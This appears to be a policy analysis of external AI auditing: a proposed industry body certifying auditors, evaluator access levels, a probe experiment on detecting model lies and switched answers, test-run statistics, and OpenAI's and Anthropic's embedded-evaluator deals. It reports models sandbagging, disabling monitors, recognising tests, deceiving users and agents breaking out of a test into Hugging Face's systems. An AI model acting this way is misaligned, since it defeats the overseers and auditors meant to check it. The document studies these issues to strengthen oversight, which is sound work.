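Suppose SAFA required 20 working days of outside testing before a release, and a member wanted to launch after five because a competitor outside SAFA was about to release a better model. The member could resign from SAFA and launch the next day, whereas a brokerage firm that resigned from FINRA would have to stop trading.

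A voluntary body can make up for some of this through contracts. Members could agree in advance to inspections and fines, and customers might refuse to buy from developers that SAFA had not approved. Thomas suggests a version of this in which the federal government would buy only from developers that follow the industry body's standards, provided that CAISI had approved those standards. If large buyers relied on SAFA's standards without such approval, developers would find it hard to stay outside SAFA but would have no public authority to appeal to.

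### The power to certify auditors

FINRA is a less useful model for certifying auditors because its own staff examine its members, whereas SAFA would reportedly decide which outsiders are qualified to examine developers. Google's June proposal involved verifying audits instead. Certification gives a body more power over auditors than verification does, because it can end an auditor's work altogether rather than only reject a bad report.

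SAFA itself would set the criteria, according to the reports. Until it has a board, that job would fall to a working group of the three companies whose models the auditors would examine. Many possible criteria sound reasonable but could exclude good auditors. Requiring a secure building makes sense for an auditor that will handle model weights, but would impose an unnecessary expense on one that only sends prompts to a model. Requiring previous work on unreleased models would favour the evaluators that developers have already chosen. If some tests required an American security clearance, foreign evaluators could not take part in them, because foreign nationals can't get one, as Thomas notes.

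Even a neutral body would find it hard to set a standard for auditors' competence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. If SAFA certified only auditors who used a fixed list of approved methods, it could exclude the people most likely to find flaws in those methods.

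Nobody has said publicly whether an auditor could appeal against a refusal. Copying FINRA's appeals process wouldn't necessarily help, because it is mainly for the firms and brokers that FINRA regulates. SAFA's members would be developers, and an auditor would probably be an outsider applying to them for permission to work. The auditor would need a separate right to appeal, preferably to someone the developers didn't appoint. It would also need to know whether it could keep working during the appeal, because a small non-profit that lost a year of contracts might have to close before it won its case.

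An auditor could also lose its certificate after publishing a critical report. Suppose an auditor finds that a member's new model disabled its own monitoring during a test, and publishes an account of it. The developer complains that the account revealed confidential details of its security, and SAFA suspends the auditor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether SAFA suspended the auditor for revealing those details or for criticizing the developer.

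A similar disagreement has arisen over employees. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article from October, reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. People without access to the records can't judge who is right. If SAFA removed a critical auditor, the public couldn't judge the reason either unless someone independent could see the evidence and publish a decision.

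A certifier needs to be able to revoke certificates, for instance when an auditor has leaked model weights or hidden a payment from the developer it was examining. The risk comes from letting developers decide in private whether an auditor has done something wrong or merely annoyed them.

How much an auditor loses by not having a certificate depends on how developers use certification. If it is optional, the auditor can still work for any developer that trusts it. If SAFA's members agree to admit only certified auditors, the auditor loses access to all their unreleased models at once. At present, an evaluator that falls out with OpenAI can still hope to work with Google or Anthropic. An uncertified auditor could still test the members' public products and publish its findings.

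### The argument that developers would capture SAFA

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. Applied to the certification of auditors, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will control SAFA through its funding, its board or the rules they write when they found it.
2. SAFA will decide who counts as a qualified auditor.
3. Auditors will need SAFA's certificate to get access to models and paid work.
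4. Developers benefit from lenient audits, because a critical one can delay a release or drive away customers.
5. SAFA will therefore tend to prefer lenient auditors, and auditors who want to keep their certificates will soften their reports.

If all this is true, certified auditors will be less critical of developers than auditors the developers have no power over. The public may also trust certified audits more because of the certificate.

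Developers control the planning. Whether they would keep control depends on the board, which does not seem to exist yet. A majority of public members would help but might not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about FINRA they call "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually pays less attention to public priorities.

It is less certain that auditors would need the certificate. No published rule would require SAFA's members to hire certified auditors. However, the six companies that agreed under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor might find it convenient to choose from SAFA's list. The certificate could then become necessary in practice.

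Developers want lenient audits of their own models, but strict audits of their competitors' models. Thomas points out that each safety rule burdens some firms more than others, so at least one developer should usually want it enforced. This is a good argument, though it is stronger for a large industry. If SAFA has only three members at first, each may be lenient with the other two because it expects the same in return.

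Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluation to the companies that paid agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison supports the critics, because that system badly damaged public trust in the ratings. But it also counts against the present system, in which each developer can choose and pay an evaluator it finds agreeable. A common minimum standard could stop a developer from hiring a friend with no experience, so SAFA could improve on today's arrangements in this respect even if developers had considerable influence over it.

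The capture argument is therefore strongest against a certificate that auditors can't work without and that developers can withdraw. It is much weaker against a minimum standard that a developer's chosen auditor has to meet, especially if auditors can get a certificate elsewhere. The reports on SAFA don't show which of these the companies intend.

### The case for industry, and who should supervise it

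A good argument for industry self-regulation is that developers know details of their models that a government agency would struggle to understand, and they can pay people who do understand them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress normally lets agencies pay. Under FINRA's procedure for minor changes, an industry body could also replace a test that had become too easy without waiting for months of public comment.

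Industry money could also pay for the secure environments and computing power that outside testers lack. Even a cautious critic of SAFA could welcome that.

But Thomas wants these advantages in a body with legal powers and a government supervisor. In his April article, he writes that the Frontier Model Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. SAFA would also lack all three. It could still be fast and expert, but it couldn't stop a developer from gaining an advantage by ignoring the rules.

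Thomas's July design includes several safeguards against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to cut its budget. The government supervisor would decide which developers had to join. It could ask the body to write a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. That power to step in would help if the body kept delaying a rule on, for example, appeals by auditors.

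The rule for appointing independent governors seems less helpful. A new one would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent governors. Thomas wants people whom both sides respect, but the rule would also let the industry governors reject anyone with a reputation for harsh audits.

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) worries about the power such a body would have over developers. If the law required membership, expulsion could stop a company from selling its model. The American constitution limits Congress's ability to give such power to a private organisation. In a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the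 merits.

More government control would address this problem but make the body slower. Frazier expects an AI version of FINRA to gradually lose authority to the government, as the securities exchanges did. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". The exchanges did not do enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

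He would instead divide the work between several private bodies. One that specialised in cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one that covered biological risks might answer to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them, and the government would either make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or block a model. If these bodies also certified auditors, an auditor that one of them refused might still find work through another. But developers might also choose auditors certified by the most lenient body, and Frazier recognises a similar danger.

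His constitutional objection applies less to SAFA as the companies now plan it, because a voluntary body can't stop anyone from selling a model. The practical objection still applies, because an auditor that can't get work without SAFA's certificate is in much the same position as a brokerage firm that can't trade without FINRA membership, except that the auditor has no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to.

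Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who pays for it. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the standards for what counts as "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Agreements with developers would tie several years of funding to model access, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. This seems the best of these proposals for the certification problem, because it uses industry's money where it is most needed and keeps it out of decisions about who is qualified. However, Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would pay for the standards.

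Another possibility is a public regulator like the one in aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous. An AI regulator with similar powers could demand access to a model and decide who was competent to inspect it. Developers couldn't remove an inspector who criticized them, though they could still complain.

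A public regulator would still depend on industry expertise. The aviation agency lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would probably be tempted to do the same, since AI companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology. But unlike SAFA, a public agency would have to answer to courts and legislators for its decisions about whom to trust.

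Australia is planning something closer to this model. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), its government announced in November that a new regulator would enforce safety rules for frontier AI companies, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. The government has not yet published draft legislation.

Anthropic, one of SAFA's three founders, has also drafted a government-run alternative for the United States. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review the largest developers. If Congress passed such a bill, an auditor that SAFA had refused might still be able to register with the government and examine SAFA's members.

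## How much access an evaluator needs

An auditor can only draw conclusions that its access supports. Some conclusions need very little access. If a tester gets the public version of a model to write a working computer virus, then the model can write one, and seeing its weights would add nothing to that finding. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but a safety filter may also have blocked the answer, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators want deeper access largely to tell these explanations apart.

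If testers can switch off the filters and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, they can rule out blocked answers and most refusals as reasons the model failed to answer. Charnock and colleagues note that reading the chain of thought also helps to distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word, help testers find rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 100 times will miss it about 99% of the time, but one with the full list of probabilities can see it in a single attempt.

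Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. White-box access lets the tester alter the model's internal activity, which can uncover behaviour that prompts alone miss, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger).

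### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, for testing models for dangerous abilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; training checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to internal activity and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; direct tests of the filters |
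| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; the model's tools; the developer's statements about its own tests; how the filters work and perform | Methods behind the developer's own tests; detailed tool and sampling settings | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; design of the scaffold; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
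| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions to its model, and a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Gradients show how small changes inside the model would change its output.

At AL1, an evaluator can report whether it found obvious dangers, but it has to take a good deal on trust. For example, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At AL2, the evaluator would know how the company had tested the model, so it could judge whether the two sets of results were comparable. At AL3, it could read the internal reports and transcripts and check them for mistakes.

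The time frames in the paper run from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The upper end is a proposal, because Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given an evaluator more than 20. External evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access. This minimum makes AL1 a little confusing, because the text describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to rerun tests or design their own, but the table lists the same minimum for AL1 and AL2. In practice, the two levels differ in what the evaluator can see and do, not in how long it has access.

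Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They point out that companies have offered fine-tuning, control over sampling and log-probabilities. However, these examples come from different companies and years, so they show that each kind of access is possible, but not that any evaluator has had all of them at once. The evidence for AL3 comes mostly from openly available models. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

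### What an auditor can claim about a company

Brundage and colleagues start from the claim an auditor wants to make, and the claims they consider are about a whole company. An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a false impression of the company that made it. For example, a developer might have excellent controls on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable research version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out as part of an agent that splits the request into harmless-looking steps.

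Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident an auditor can be. The numbers don't match those used by Charnock and colleagues, who count logits (the raw scores from which a model's word probabilities come) as grey-box access, while AAL-1 already includes them.

| | Typical length | What the auditor gets | A claim it could make | What it must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
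| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; chain of thought and logits; some documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's statements are broadly true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
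| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

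In the secret virology test example, an AAL-1 auditor could judge the danger with its own questions, but confirming the developer's 58% score would require an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-2 auditor would also check that the model it tested was the one customers were using, but it still might not learn about a second, more dangerous model that nobody had mentioned.

When a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to infer that it would reflect badly on the company, as financial auditors do. This seems right, as long as someone independent can decide what counts as a good reason.

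They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

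Both sets of levels are based on expert judgement. An auditor who can inspect a model's internals will plausibly catch more problems than one who can't, but neither paper measures how many more.

### An experiment on access, data and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) try to measure how well an auditor performs as it gets more access, more data or a more powerful tool. They also ask whether more of one can make up for a lack of another.

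In their set-up, an auditor wants to estimate a property ψ of a model. The auditor collects information S from the model and feeds it to a probe, a small neural network h whose output h(S) is the estimate of ψ. The researchers already know the true values of ψ, so they can train the probe on some examples and score it on others.

They then vary three resources:

- **Access (ℓ).** At ℓ = 0 the probe sees only the model's output. At ℓ = 1 it also gets the raw score or word probabilities behind the output. Higher levels add the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, beginning with the one nearest the output.
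- **Data (n).** This is the number of queries the auditor can make, or in the language-model experiment the number of transcripts it has.
- **Compute (p).** This is the number of parameters in the probe. It measures how complicated a pattern the auditor's tool can learn, and not how many hours of computing time the auditor gets.

For each combination of ℓ, n and p, the researchers train probes and record the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). They then draw level curves, which connect combinations with equal scores. If a curve connects a point with little access and much data to a point with much access and little data, the auditor can substitute one for the other. If extra access never improves the score, it is not worth asking for. P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because somebody might invent a better probe.

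#### Unfair predictions

The first experiment concerned fairness. A model that makes yes-or-no predictions, for example about loan applications, may say yes more often to one group than to another. The fairness gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the model's prediction and A marks the group. If the model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries from which to estimate each gap.

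More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without access to its internals.

#### Switched answers

In the second experiment, a dishonest developer received a query x and sent back the model's response to a different input, x̃. The researchers chose x̃ so that the model's prediction flipped but its confidence stayed about the same. The probe had to tell honest responses from switched ones. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random switched response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

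With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the different amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. That brings the average to only about 0.69, but this includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing. Beyond about 100 queries, more data hardly helped.

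The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model was unsure about those inputs, so its raw scores were close to zero, which revealed the switch almost every time. An auditor would therefore not have needed access to the hidden layers to catch a careless developer.

The developer in the experiment also sent real internal activity, though for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing several layers of false activity would be harder than changing an output. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a developer that controls the servers could try to invent such activity.

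#### Lies by language models

The third experiment used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer honestly or to deceive. One deceptive reply from Llama described Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a traditional dish. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got the answer right. The probe's input consisted of the question and the reply, without the hidden instruction.

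Here the hidden layer nearest the output made the biggest difference, adding 0.13 to the AUROC on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Mistral was an exception, because 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave better results than 100 transcripts with one layer (0.88 against 0.85), so extra data could replace access. Results from the reply text alone also varied, from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. A rule about the minimum access an auditor needs could therefore be too strict for one model and too lax for another.

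The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them, without retraining, on models that denied knowing the answer to a question about weapons, chose a wrong option on purpose, or misdescribed their own character. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. When models chose wrong options on purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data made the hidden-layer probes slightly worse on average, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

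Deeper access helped least when a model chose a wrong option on purpose, which is quite close to sandbagging. White-box access may therefore not settle whether a model is sandbagging.

#### How far the results go

Goyal and colleagues could run these experiments because they had full access and knew the right answers, but an auditor of a new frontier model has neither. The auditor would have to train its probe on lies already identified, which may not resemble the lies it is looking for. The classifiers in the first two experiments had only five inputs each, and none of the three tasks measured a dangerous ability. Good human testers usually choose their next question after seeing the last answer, which the auditor couldn't do. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect somewhat worse results.

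The paper concludes that access, data and compute can be interchangeable. Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", and give the example of backdoors, which are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The experiments support both views to some extent. For the fairness gap, outputs and enough queries can be enough. For switched answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only the prediction. For lies, whether more queries could make up for limited access depended on the model.

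I would not read much into the exact exchange rates, but the useful general lesson is that a rule specifying only "grey-box access" doesn't determine whether an audit can succeed. The rule should start from the question the auditor has to answer. A pooled test set gives auditors more data, so it will help most with questions about a model's outputs and least with questions about what the model or its developer is hiding.

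### How many runs a test needs

The length of an evaluator's access matters even when the test is ready on the first day. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent attacks a computer outside its assigned task. Each run takes four hours, and the evaluator can do ten at once, day and night, so it completes 60 runs a day. The agent makes no such attack in any of them.

The true failure rate, q, can be above zero even when no failures are seen. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

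| Testing time | Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 300 | 1% |
| 28 days | 1,680 | about 0.18% |
| 50 days | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, so an evaluator with that much time still could not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Whether this matters depends on how much people use the agent. If customers gave it 100,000 tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 100 attacks a day.

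If the evaluator got only four days, as SecureBio did with Astra, it would complete 240 runs instead of 300, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.25%. One failure in 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%. If the developer allowed 100 runs at once, the evaluator could complete its 3,000 runs in five days. A higher rate limit can replace extra days when the only problem is the number of runs, but people still need time to read transcripts, notice that a task is broken and write a better one.

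The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, the evaluator has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10% rather than 1%. When repeats are only partly correlated, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%.

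A fault that affects every run is worse, because adding runs makes the result more precise without correcting the fault. If a mistake in the network settings prevents the agent from reaching any outside computer, 3,000 runs without an attack prove nothing. The same is true if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would for a customer.

A change to the model has a similar effect. Suppose the developer replaces it halfway through the 28 days. The evaluator then has only 840 runs on the version that customers will get, so the bound for that version is about 0.36%, twice what the evaluator expected. If the developer doesn't mention the change, the evaluator will add all the runs together and report 0.18%. If the developer replaced the model four days before the end, the evaluator would have only 240 runs on the new version. Charnock and colleagues recognise this as a drawback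 of early testing, since a model can change a great deal in the 20 business days before its release.

### What a shared test environment could fix

A shared test environment would help most with short tests. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build scaffolds or rerun failed tests. If the isolated network, tasks and scoring software worked on the first day, evaluators could spend more time testing. The environment could also record the exact prompts and settings of each run, so another team could repeat it.

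It would help less with rate limits. An agent test needs computing power for both the simulated network and the model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. Extra machines for the network are no use if the developer limits how many requests evaluators can send to the model. Brundage and colleagues ask for permissive limits even with the most basic access, but only the model's owner can grant them.

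Evaluators must also rely on the model's owner for log-probabilities, internal activity, older checkpoints and a version without refusals. They can try to get around refusals with jailbreaks, but if these fail, they still don't know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguards held. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues, and a better test environment would not have given them that access.

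A shared environment could only partly solve the problem of unannounced changes. A developer can alter a system without changing the model's weights, for example by rewriting the system prompt, loosening a filter, adding a tool or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A shared environment could send the same few hundred prompts every morning and warn evaluators if the pattern of answers shifted. This would catch some changes, though probably not a subtle one that affected only rare requests. The owner would still have to keep the old version running or give the evaluator more time with the new one.

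If developers ran the environment, it would carry the same risk as a secret test set that they held, and they might also watch the tests. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop the company being examined from observing or influencing the work. Consortium members would have to agree that none of them could read the records of an outsider's tests.

Developers would also benefit from sharing. Charnock and colleagues list developers' limited staff time as one of the two main obstacles to wider access, since somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work. If every evaluator used the same environment and procedures, a developer would have to do much of this only once and would have a weaker excuse for giving an evaluator only a week of access.

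## Contracts: who is chosen, who pays and what may be published

A shared test environment would make outside testing easier, but no developer would have to let anyone test its models there. Where no law gives an evaluator a right to see an unreleased model, a contract with the developer determines who tests it, what they examine, how long they have, who pays them and what they may tell the public.

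In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms of these agreements are the most detailed public evidence so far of what a developer will accept.

### Who gets chosen

Developers pick their own evaluators. Anthropic picked Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and that in many cases it also approves each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but several of the terms it criticises come from the evaluators' own announcements.

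A developer has an obvious reason to choose a friendly evaluator. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so with METR, which had already helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The blogger thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has fallen short of its promise, still calls all four of its picks good in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Evaluators with no ties to AI companies would be hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with these companies. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such employees. A rule against any connection would exclude many of the most competent testers, so disclosure and recusal are probably more realistic.

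The companies worry that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion. Company employees would watch the evaluators work, and evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. If the second rule covered only individuals, METR could send different people to each company, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could not work inside Anthropic while it was assessing OpenAI. Because there are so few evaluation organisations, companies would then quickly run out of evaluators, and no evaluator could compare two companies' practices from the inside.

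### What OpenAI's evaluators may examine

All four agreements concern alignment or the safeguards around it, and two of them involve specific stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour, and the records of the model's attempts are called rollouts. Post-training is the later work that turns a raw model into a usable product. The table combines OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes at length, with the evaluators' announcements and press coverage.

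| | What it examines | What it may see | Reported length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems; approved staff | Four months, with six people | Two reports, after redaction |
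| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | None | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models; the tests and their results; safety documents; approved researchers | Six weeks | Findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
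| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internal models and systems, described only as "deep access" | None | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly specified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether its reasoning would reveal it. To answer the first, Apollo needs to know what the model was rewarded for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code, along with training results that include the rewards and any available reasoning traces. It can also query intermediate versions of models.

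METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. If a model learned to hide its mistakes during a different run, METR might never see the evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. In October METR had written that outside experiments would ideally come with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to a second, wider METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two haven't settled its scope.

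ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the four agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. But thezvi points out that none of the evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This leaves most of an auditor's work undone. Apollo, for example, could find that a model tried to disable a monitor, but it wouldn't be Apollo's job to check whether managers then followed the company's rules for such an event.

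### Time and access inside OpenAI

The evaluators have more time at OpenAI than many earlier outside testers had. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Transluce has six weeks, or 30 business days, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its team working on site. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Apollo's six people will put in 24 person-months if they all work full time.

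It also helps to start testing earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of models before release, for instance to measure GPT-5's hacking ability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version shortly before release miss a good deal. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger may also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by querying the model.

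The bigger shortfall is in access. On 12 September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

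These limits make some discoveries much less likely. Suppose an engineer knows that a monitor failed for a week in August. An employee investigating the problem might find a complaint about it on Slack or hear about it at lunch. An embedded evaluator would have to guess that they should ask about August, and then ask somebody on the approved list.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true, but it is narrower than what Altman promised. The fuller access he promised has at least one precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), which compares seven companies, records that Anthropic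 gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. A single trusted researcher is easier to accommodate than a team of six, but the example weakens the argument that such access is impossible.

The pilot with Apollo may have narrowed since it was announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo might not be able to answer most of its four questions. This rests on a short article in a minor outlet, and no fuller statement from either side seems to be available, so it is too early to put much weight on it.

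### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first of this round of promises on 12 September, when he said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR reports that the Faculty staff will have employee-like access.

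When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report its findings. It has also been talking to METR and other non-profits, which plan to try out parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published terms as detailed as those of OpenAI's evaluators, so outsiders can't confirm whether it gives better access than OpenAI.

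### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's members are independent testing organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce.

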